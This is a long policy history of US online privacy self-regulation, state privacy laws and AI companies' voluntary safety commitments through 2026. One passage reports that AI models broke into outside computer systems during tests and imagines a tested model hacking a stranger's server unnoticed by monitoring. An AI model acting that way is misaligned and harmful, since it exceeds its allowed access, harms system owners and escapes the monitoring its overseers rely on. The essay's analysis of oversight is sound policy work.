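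TRUSTe tested whether sites kept their privacy promises by planting identifiable entries in a company's database, asking for their removal, and checking whether the company honoured the request. If it suspected a violation, it could send in an outside auditor. The Better Business Bureau opened a rival programme, BBBOnLine, in March 1999. It charged companies between $150 and $3,000 a year, depending on their sales, and offered to settle disputes between customers and sites.

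The main difficulty with the privacy seal programs was that joining was voluntary. By May 2000 TRUSTe had licensed more than 1,200 sites and BBBOnLine more than 450, a tiny share of the web. A company that intended to sell its customers' data had little reason to apply. IBM, Microsoft and Disney tried to create an incentive by announcing that they would not advertise on sites without fair privacy practices, which put pressure on smaller sites that depended on advertising.

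### The children's law

Congress acted on children's data before the end of the year. On October 21, 1998, four months after the FTC's request, Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as part of a large spending law. That law also contained the Child Online Protection Act, an anti-pornography law that courts later struck down. The privacy law applies to sites aimed at children under 13 and to sites that know they are collecting data from them. These sites must tell parents what they collect, in most cases get verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents see the data and stop its further use.

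Pitofsky had said such a law would "put parents in control". Online services had used parental empowerment as an argument against a law on indecency, but it could just as easily support legislation, because a parent cannot control what a website does with a child's address unless the site has to ask the parent. It also helped that the industry had little to gain by defending the existing practice, and that the Alliance had adopted a parental notification policy.

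The law kept a role for self-regulation by letting industry groups ask the FTC to approve their own codes, which had to meet the law's standards. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group that campaigns for privacy, found in *Many Failures* (2011) that few companies joined such programmes. In their view, this is because self-regulation loses most of its appeal once it can no longer prevent a law. The law also had weaknesses. Many general-audience sites responded by barring users under 13, and children could get in by giving a false age.

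### One survey, two conclusions

The industry's case for self-regulation on adult privacy depended on the next survey. Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, conducted it in the week of March 8, 1999, with industry funding. She examined 361 sites from a list of the web's 7,500 busiest servers. Ninety-three percent collected personal information, and 66 percent now posted some kind of privacy disclosure.

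In a statement on the FTC's website, Pitofsky called this "a remarkable increase" on the previous year's 14 percent. But the FTC had drawn its 1998 sites at random from a business directory that included obscure companies, while Culnan's list favoured large sites. The change among the most popular sites, from 71 percent to 93 percent, is a better guide. It was a real improvement, but from a much higher starting point.

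Culnan also counted sites whose disclosures touched on all four principles. Critics and supporters could take several percentages from this one count, as the endnotes to the Commission's July 1999 report, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), explain:

| Sites counted | As a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 36 sites with a statement on each principle | All 361 sites | 10% |
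| 32 of those sites, which also gave contact details | All 361 sites | 8.9% |
| The same 32 sites | Sites that collected personal information | 9.5% |
| The same 32 sites | Sites that collected information and disclosed something | 13.6% |

The last figure is the most flattering because it leaves out every site that said nothing about privacy. People sometimes round it to 14 percent, which makes it easy to confuse with the 14 percent from 1998, the share of sites that disclosed anything at all. The CDT (2000) preferred 9.5 percent, and told Congress that only this share of sites provided the notices the Alliance itself called for.

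The commissioners also disagreed about what the survey showed. In July 1999 they voted 3–1 to report that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". Orson Swindle, who agreed with the conclusion, complained that his colleagues had buried the good news in the middle of the report. He thought it unfair to expect sites to meet all four principles when the Commission had set them out only a year earlier. Sheila Anthony, who dissented in part, was "dismayed" that nearly every site collected personal information and so few met all four principles. She wanted minimum federal standards, and said the Commission had been encouraging voluntary action since 1996.

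Swindle and Anthony could both cite Culnan accurately because Swindle was judging the direction of change and Anthony was judging the level it had reached. Culnan's survey counted only companies' statements, so neither could learn from it whether companies did what their notices promised.

The alliance of companies and civil liberties groups that had fought the Communications Decency Act broke up over this dispute. EFF had helped found TRUSTe, but CDT published a critical reading of the survey, and the privacy group EPIC testified for a federal privacy bill. The bill's two sponsors were Conrad Burns, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, the co-author of Section 230, who was by then a senator. Modeled on the children's law, it would have required sites to post their privacy practices and let people limit disclosure of their information.

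### The Commission asks for a law

The FTC ran its own survey again in February and March 2000, using sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. One sample was 335 sites chosen at random, and the other was 91 of the 100 busiest. This time the staff read the notices as well as counting them (FTC, *Privacy Online*, 2000).

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad sample** | 674 sites | 361 sites | 335 sites |
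| Posted any disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Posted a full privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| Addressed all four principles | Not measured | 10% | 20% |
| **Most popular sites** | 111 sites | 100 sites | 91 sites |
| Posted any disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Addressed all four principles | Not measured | 22% | 42% |

The 2000 figures for all four principles count only sites that collected identifying information, which was nearly all of them.

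The scoring was generous. A site that posted only "This is a Secure Order Form" counted as having made a disclosure. A site earned credit for notice if it had a privacy policy and said anything about what information it collected, how it used it and whether it passed it on. Even so, only 55 percent of the random sample earned that credit, and only 41 percent met the standards for both notice and choice. Some sites promised never to share data without consent but obtained that consent through a pre-ticked box at the bottom of a registration form. Many reserved the right to change their policies later. Only 8 percent of the random sample displayed a privacy seal, although 45 percent of the busiest sites did.

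In May 2000 the Commission voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would require commercial sites to follow all four principles, with self-regulation as a supplement. In a 27-page dissent, Swindle accused the majority of ignoring the costs (FTC, 2000). This was a fair objection, because the majority wanted to require access and security but leave the Commission or another agency to define those terms later. The Commission's advisory committee of 40 experts had just failed to agree on how much access people should have to their own data.

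Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, thought that clear notices would usually be enough and that any law should cover shops as well as websites. He also doubted that more notices had made people better informed. In his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he warned that customers might take any mention of privacy as a sign that a site protected it. He was criticizing the main statistic the industry had been using to defend itself.

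### The industry divides and the threat passes

The companies no longer agreed on whether to resist privacy legislation. At a Senate hearing after the Commission's request, none of the business witnesses asked Congress to do nothing, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. AOL's representative warned against a sweeping new regulatory system, and Varney spoke for the Alliance about the progress of self-regulation. eWeek later reported that AOL, Hewlett-Packard and Intel favoured basic federal privacy rules, while Experian, which sells data about consumers, opposed any law. Microsoft wanted Congress to slow down. All of these companies except Hewlett-Packard belonged to the Alliance, which took no position.

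Companies had several reasons to accept a law. Valentine noticed that businesses were starting to worry about having to meet fifty different state standards, an early form of the argument companies made after states began passing general privacy laws in 2018. A large company that already had a privacy policy could also meet a federal minimum cheaply, whereas Experian's business depended on information that people had not given it directly.

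Other companies spent money on persuasion. In June 2000, a month after the FTC's request, IBM, Procter & Gamble, Ford, AT&T and others set up the Privacy Leadership Initiative. They announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to teach consumers how to protect their privacy with technology.

The Commission changed its position after President George W. Bush appointed Timothy Muris, a law professor, as its chairman in 2001. That October Muris said the FTC would stop asking for a general online privacy law and would spend about 50 percent more on enforcing existing ones. He argued that nobody yet knew how to write a workable law. After the September 11 attacks, Congress was also much more interested in security than in commercial privacy. Industry lobbying may have contributed, but Swindle and Leary had made similar arguments inside the Commission, and the election had changed who was in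 charge. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the coalition persuaded anyone.

### The Network Advertising Initiative

Privacy policies did little about companies that people never knowingly visited. An advertising network places advertisements on many sites and can read its own cookie on each of them, and so follow a person from a news site to a shop to a medical site. At an FTC workshop in November 1999, the networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative, which twelve companies joined. They drafted standards with the FTC's support and published them in 2000, and the commissioners voted on the plan.

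The main protection was an opt-out cookie, which the networks placed in the browsers of people who asked not to receive targeted advertising. But people who cared about privacy were likely to delete their cookies, which also deleted the opt-out. Advertisers later developed other ways of tracking people that the standards did not cover.

The group assigned enforcement to TRUSTe, which was itself a member for a year. TRUSTe reported less and less about complaints until it stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the standards required. By 2002 only two members were left. The group later let companies join as associates without meeting the full standards, and by 2006 associates outnumbered regular members. It revised its rules in 2008, when the FTC was again interested in targeted advertising.

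### How the other bodies faded

Gellman and Dixon describe the same pattern across the industry. Companies quickly founded organisations when regulators were watching and stopped supporting them when the regulators lost interest. Gellman and Dixon call the result a "Potemkin Village" of privacy protection, after the fake settlements that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

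The Alliance seems to have done nothing substantial after 2001. In May 2011 its website still listed about 30 members, including a company that no longer existed. The Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years, and its web address later led to an unrelated page about microwave popcorn and lung disease. BBBOnLine, which had the most demanding rules, stopped taking applicants in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its rules were too demanding for companies that mainly wanted to avoid a law.

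An earlier group, the Individual Reference Services Group, represented companies that sold information for identifying and locating people. It formed in 1997 under FTC scrutiny and closed in 2001, saying that a new financial privacy law had made it unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive because the law covered banks and other financial institutions, not the group's members. That seems too harsh, since rules issued under the law restricted the data members could get from credit bureaus, and the group had just lost a lawsuit against those rules. It is still plausible that the group lost interest in self-regulation, because the rules did not cover everything it had promised to control.

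Some of the decline probably had other causes. The dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 bankrupted many internet companies, and these groups must have lost members as a result. The crash cannot explain why the Network Advertising Initiative published no audits, or why the initiative recovered just as the FTC's interest returned. Gellman and Dixon left TRUSTe out of their review because it had changed so much. TRUSTe outlasted the other groups, became a for-profit company in 2008, and in 2014 settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

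### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation can point to its speed. In two years, privacy policies went from rare to nearly universal among large sites, without an act of Congress. The children's law applied to only a small part of the web, yet the FTC needed more than a year after its passage to write the final rules. Valentine argued that industry codes also avoid conflicts with the First Amendment. She did not think such codes were sufficient, and warned that companies might not disclose their practices, to avoid competing on privacy.

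Privacy notices spread quickly, partly because of the threat of a law. They spread fastest while the Federal Trade Commission was counting them and Congress was considering bills. When California began requiring commercial sites to post privacy policies in 2004, most large sites already had one.

A better argument is that the promises were enforceable. In August 1998 the FTC brought its first online privacy case, against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages. GeoCities had promised its members not to release certain information without permission, and the FTC alleged that it had broken that promise. No general privacy law applied, but misleading customers was already illegal. GeoCities agreed to explain its practices prominently and to get parents' consent before collecting data from children. The FTC has used this method ever since. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an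 earlier settlement over its privacy promises, far more than any sanction a seal programme could impose. Some people make the same case for AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

This method gave companies an incentive to write vague policies that promised little. The FTC could punish a site that broke a promise, but it generally could not make a site that wasn't aimed at children post a policy or follow the four principles. The ticked boxes and reserved rights that the FTC's staff found in 2000 fit that incentive. The failures that Gellman and Dixon describe are therefore compatible with the GeoCities case. Self-regulation produced promises that a public agency could enforce, but the industry's own bodies rarely enforced them and had little reason to make them stronger.

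The FTC's economic forecast was wrong. In 2000 the commission told Congress that online commerce would not reach its full potential without a privacy law, and cited an estimate that privacy fears could cost retailers up to $18 billion in sales by 2002. Congress did not pass a general law, and online shopping grew enormously even though people kept telling pollsters that they worried about their data. Swindle's opposing forecast, that legislation could "severely stifle the thriving New Economy", was never tested in the years he had in mind.

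## State privacy laws and the patchwork argument, 2018 to 2026

Congress never passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000, and no state passed one until California did in June 2018. Many companies that had resisted a federal law then began asking for one, provided it replaced state laws. They relied mainly on the patchwork argument.

### California and the ballot measure

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for most of a campaign to put a privacy law on the California ballot. By the spring of 2018 he had more than 600,000 signatures, far more than he needed. Google, Facebook and AT&T were among the companies that funded the opposition, though Facebook withdrew in April after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if legislators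 passed an acceptable law by June 28, the last day he could withdraw it. Legislators also had a reason to agree, because they cannot easily amend a law that voters have approved. They wrote and passed a bill in about a week, with no votes against it, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the deadline.

The Internet Association, a trade association of large online companies, said it would not block the bill because the ballot measure was worse. The measure would have let people sue over violations generally, while the law allowed lawsuits only over certain data breaches. According to *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), the law let Californians find out what a business had collected about them, have it deleted and refuse its sale, and barred the business from penalising them for doing so. In November 2020 voters approved a later ballot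 measure, Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and created a state agency to enforce it.

In September 2018 the US Chamber of Commerce called for a federal privacy law that would override state laws, and representatives of Google, Amazon and AT&T told a Senate committee that they supported federal legislation. AOL and Intel had already favoured basic federal rules in 2000, and Microsoft had called for a general law since 2005, but most of the industry asked Congress to act only after a large state had done so.

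### The Virginia draft

In *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022), Justin Brookman of the advocacy group Consumer Reports says that companies first hoped Congress would override the states, and began promoting their own state bills when it did not.

The bill they promoted most began in Washington State in 2019, where it failed year after year despite support from large technology companies. State Senator Dave Marsden introduced a similar bill in Virginia. He told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft, as the news site Protocol had already reported. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which drew on confidential company documents, found that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years. Microsoft and Amazon testified for the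 bill, according to EFF. Companies in other industries, including Volkswagen, JP Morgan Chase and Roanoke Gas, also disclosed lobbying on it, according to *HB2307*, a page from VPAP, a Virginia group that tracks money in politics. The bill became law in March 2021.

Marsden did not think the draft's origin was a scandal. He said that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything" and that privacy groups had been "asleep at the switch". The groups replied that they could not campaign in every state at once. In Utah, five large technology companies had 23 registered lobbyists while the legislature considered its privacy bill. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group to ask for stronger protections at public hearings.

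Trade associations then promoted the Virginia law in other states. The most specialised was the State Privacy and Security Coalition, a non-profit group set up by technology, retail and advertising companies and run by a law firm. It helped the sponsor of Utah's bill present new wording, and it asked Hawaii's legislators to drop their bill because it differed too much from Virginia's law. In Alaska, Microsoft commented on a bill, as did five associations it belonged to, including the Network Advertising Initiative from the self-regulation campaign of 2000. Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for the largest companies and two of their associations in 31 states.

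A sponsor's own account is strong evidence of who drafted Virginia's law. The evidence for other states is weaker, and Feathers and Ng acknowledge that nobody can measure how much the lobbying changed the bills. Reuters also reported that Amazon had killed or weakened more than three dozen bills in 25 states, but that figure comes from Amazon's internal documents, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success to their employer. But legislators who objected to the campaign give similar accounts. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, said in 2024 that the state's chamber of commerce, informed by large companies in the coalition, had demanded that his stronger bill not advance. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), given to Congress on behalf of the privacy group EPIC, quotes him.

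### What spread from Virginia

Virginia's law lets people see, correct, delete and move their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. It applies to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Virginians, or 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue from selling data. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, so people can complain if a company ignores their request, but they cannot sue.

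By the end of June 2026, 24 states had general consumer privacy laws, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont had joined that year. Counts differ slightly because some lists leave out Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. In *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (2026), Goodloe told Congress on behalf of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, that 21 of the 22 laws she counted shared one structure and that no state had copied California's. Her count left out Louisiana and Vermont, but Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes both states' laws as broadly following Virginia's. On that basis, 23 of the 24 states use the Virginia model.

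The companies did not get everything they wanted from these states. Feathers and Ng identified three main requests:

| What the companies asked for | What states had done by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| No private lawsuits | Every state agreed, except that California allows them over data breaches |
| A narrow definition of "selling" data | States differ, and Republican-led legislatures chose narrower definitions in 2026 |
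| No duty to obey a browser setting that opts a person out on every website | Twelve states imposed the duty |

States have also amended the model. Maryland lets companies collect only the data they reasonably need to provide the product a customer requested, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Virginia itself now bans the sale of precise location data. Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) reported that Maryland and Connecticut had become stricter than California. Republican-led states were moving the other way, with wider exemptions and fewer required assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026). The industry's template set the structure of these laws and kept private lawsuits out of them, but states still decided how strict to make them.

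### The federal bills of 2022 and 2024

A federal privacy law has to settle whether it overrides state laws and whether individuals can sue. Most Republicans and businesses want it to override state laws but oppose letting individuals sue, while many Democrats take the opposite position on both. Congress has twice tried the obvious compromise of overriding state laws in exchange for letting individuals sue.

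The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited what companies could collect, overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, with two California Democrats opposed. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, then objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and the bill never reached the House floor. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to its private lawsuits.

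Two years later Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, drafted the American Privacy Rights Act. It gave people a stronger right to sue, and House Republican leaders opposed it partly for that reason. Civil rights groups turned against it after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June 2024 the House committee cancelled a vote on the bill shortly before the meeting was due to start.

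Privacy advocates' opposition to preemption only partly explains the failures. EPIC disliked the preemption clauses in both bills but supported the bills because it judged their rules stronger than most state laws. Fitzgerald told Congress that the lawsuit provisions were also a negotiated compromise, allowing only court orders and compensation for actual losses. The compromise still failed because Californians thought they would lose protections and many Republicans and businesses would not accept any private lawsuits.

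### The 2026 bill

House Republicans gave up on trading a private right to sue for preemption of state law. In April 2026 Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and allow no private lawsuits (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). The bill would give people nationwide roughly the rights in the Virginia model. Enforcers would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before taking action.

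At a hearing on June 3, Gus Bilirakis, the Republican subcommittee chairman, called the state laws "confusing" for businesses and said that Americans' protection depended on where they lived, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). His second point is strong, because residents of more than half the states have no general privacy law. Fitzgerald replied that the bill was worse than no federal law, because it would cancel stronger state rules and let companies collect whatever their privacy notices disclosed. She went too far when she called the bill weaker than the weakest state law. Goodloe pointed out that it requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, which the laws in Iowa and Utah do not.

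Democratic attorneys general from more than a dozen states, including Virginia, also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Johnson argued in *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) that a later Congress would face the same problem, because neither party can pass a privacy law alone.

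### What the patchwork costs

The usual figure for the cost of differing state laws is $1 trillion over ten years. It comes from Castro and his colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is partly funded by technology companies and favours preemption. They estimated that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, of which small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion.

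The estimate assumes that all 50 states pass their own laws. The researchers counted the privacy restrictions each state adopted between 2003 and 2021, from a list of 15 kinds. They added other states' restrictions to each state's count, giving more weight to states with a larger share of consumer products, consumer finance and advertising. They then estimated how these totals affected earnings in each industry, assuming that industries that spend more on software per worker are more exposed.

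This method adds two states' restrictions to the score whether they are identical or conflicting, so it does not measure the cost of differences between laws. The result is closer to an estimate of what privacy regulation costs companies across state lines, and a uniform federal law would also cost them something. In 2019 ITIF estimated that a single national law like California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year, a figure that Inside Cybersecurity's *ITIF warns in research report* also gives. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the patchwork estimate leaves out what each state's law costs businesses at home, but they suggest that a strict federal law would not remove most of the expense.

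Castro and his colleagues called their trillion-dollar estimate a rough projection, but advocates left out that qualification. When only thirteen states had passed privacy laws, the trade association SIIA cited the estimate as a cost of failing to pass a federal law, without mentioning that it assumed laws in all fifty states.

Other estimates measure different costs. ITIF put the cost of California's law at $78 billion a year, $46 billion of it within the state. A study that California's attorney general commissioned estimated that in-state businesses would face a one-time cost of about $55 billion to prepare to comply.

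### Whether differing laws proved unworkable

A retailer with customers in every state can run one privacy programme instead of 24. It can build a single system for handling requests to see, correct or delete data, and obey browser opt-out signals everywhere because twelve states require it. It then has to handle exceptions such as California's law, which also covers employees and business contacts. Byte Back recommends this nationwide approach and describes the common requirements as a de facto national standard. Most of the laws also try to exempt small businesses, according to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), although the threshold varies.

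Companies still face compliance costs. Goodloe counted at least 29 amendments to state privacy laws, and a company has to check each one even if it changes nothing for that company. Smaller firms without specialist lawyers find this hardest. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) still calls the patchwork "unworkable in the long term". But companies have been complying with a growing number of these laws since 2020, so the evidence so far better supports the complaint that the patchwork is expensive than the prediction that it would fail.

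In 2025 Ben Rossen, an associate general counsel at OpenAI, conceded that the patchwork of state privacy laws, though "not ideal", had become "manageable" because the laws shared concepts and provisions. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported the remark during the debate over a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Rossen was arguing that a patchwork of AI laws would be harmful, so he had no obvious reason to play down the burden of privacy laws.

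He argued that AI laws would not converge in the same way. States define AI differently, he said, and legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, some of them on national security. The argument has some merit, because a privacy law regulates one activity, the handling of personal data, while AI bills cover subjects as different as faked images and the safety of the most capable models, so no single template could work for all of them. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that judges could not draw a clear line between AI and ordinary statistical prediction.

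The number of bills is weaker evidence, because most bills fail. Castro and his colleagues counted 72 state privacy bills between 2018 and 2021, but only three states had general privacy laws by the end of 2021. Companies helped privacy laws converge by offering legislators a common text and lobbying for it state by state. They could do the same for AI, one subject at a time.

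## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, began making promises about safety before any state had passed a law on it. Between 2023 and 2026 they signed four sets of commitments: with the Biden White House, at a summit in Seoul, with the Trump White House and with the French president. None of the four set a penalty for companies that broke their commitments.

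### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Joe Biden. They would test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they would keep them until a law covered much the same issues.

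Eight more companies signed that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. A company could meet the commitment to outside testing by choosing a few testers itself and giving them as little time as it liked. It was also unclear how long the commitments lasted after Biden left office. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed its page about them. Anthropic said it still stood by them.

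### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit funded by its members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes recommended practices and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, partly with money from charitable donors. It does not audit or penalise its members, so Infosecurity Magazine's headline overstated its role by describing it as a body "to regulate AI". The Online Privacy Alliance did not audit or penalise its members either, but it could at least leave that work to the seal programmes.

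### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Samsung, the French company Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more signed later.

The Seoul text was more specific than the 2023 one. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become intolerable without safeguards, and explain how the company would test for them. If a company could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or release the model. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. The main check was publication, which let outsiders compare a company's actions with its framework.

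### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the most direct test of the 2023 promises. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

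A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It may guard its model weights well but say little about it, partly because the details would help a thief. Several of the later signers also build few large models, so some commitments fit them badly. The 1999 survey of privacy notices had the same limitation. The low score does show that outsiders could not tell a careful company from a careless one, and the researchers concluded that companies should publish evidence that others can verify.

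METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a Seoul framework by the end of 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded those twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best part of every framework would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have closed many of the gaps without new research, by adopting what others had already published. The companies had never agreed to meet this demanding standard, and SaferAI campaigns for stricter rules.

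Some companies failed more clearly on timing. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish revising it within three months, but it did not publish the revision until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published the model's safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google denied this. Companies could also rewrite their frameworks, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

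### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's first voluntary safety arrangement with AI companies came from an executive order of June 2026. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework gives officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework or its test criteria, and the Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objected that only a handful of large companies would know them. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI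 Framework*, 2026).

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

The accord was largely the industry's own work. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the signing lunch, but neither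 company signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. For example, if a model under test broke into a stranger's server and the monitoring missed it, the internal team and the auditor should find out why, and the directors should make sure the problem is fixed. The reports all go to the company's own board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board.

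The signers set no dates in September. On December 3 they agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported them in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
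| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors arrive a month before there is any minimum standard for them to audit against. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also have no deadline for finishing.

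### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. That does not by itself make the audit unreliable. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but American law requires those audits, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the audit firms and can discipline them. Congress created the board after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts.

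The AI auditors have no such supervisor. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor of technology companies argued that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly so that firms that do poor work cannot undercut those that do it properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal, puts credible oversight of auditors first among its conditions. It also suggests graded assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. It recommends examining the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as individual models.

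NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, a US government report, warned that strict credential requirements could leave too few people qualified to evaluate AI systems. Such a shortage is a practical concern because six companies all need an auditor by the same December 31 deadline.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's list, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The call was still open to new signers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*,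 which probably explains the extra countries but not the missing company.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down even during training or internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company plenty of room to decline. Companies and governments agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, and governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers. Unlike the accord, the call commits its signers to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That adds little for companies that sell in the European Union, which has an AI law. The United States had no general federal standard for the call to refer to.

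CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not join, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed only the latter.

### Compared with the privacy seals

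The accord resembles late-1990s privacy seals such as TRUSTe's because in both cases a company pays an outsider to check it.

| | Privacy seals | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Industry groups, while the FTC pressed its own four principles | Each company, with regular meetings among the signers |
| Who pays the checker | The website, through a fee | The company, which hires the auditor |
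| What follows a breach | Loss of the seal, and possibly an FTC case | No set penalty |
| Threat of a law | The FTC and Congress, until 2001 | Weak from the president, stronger from states |

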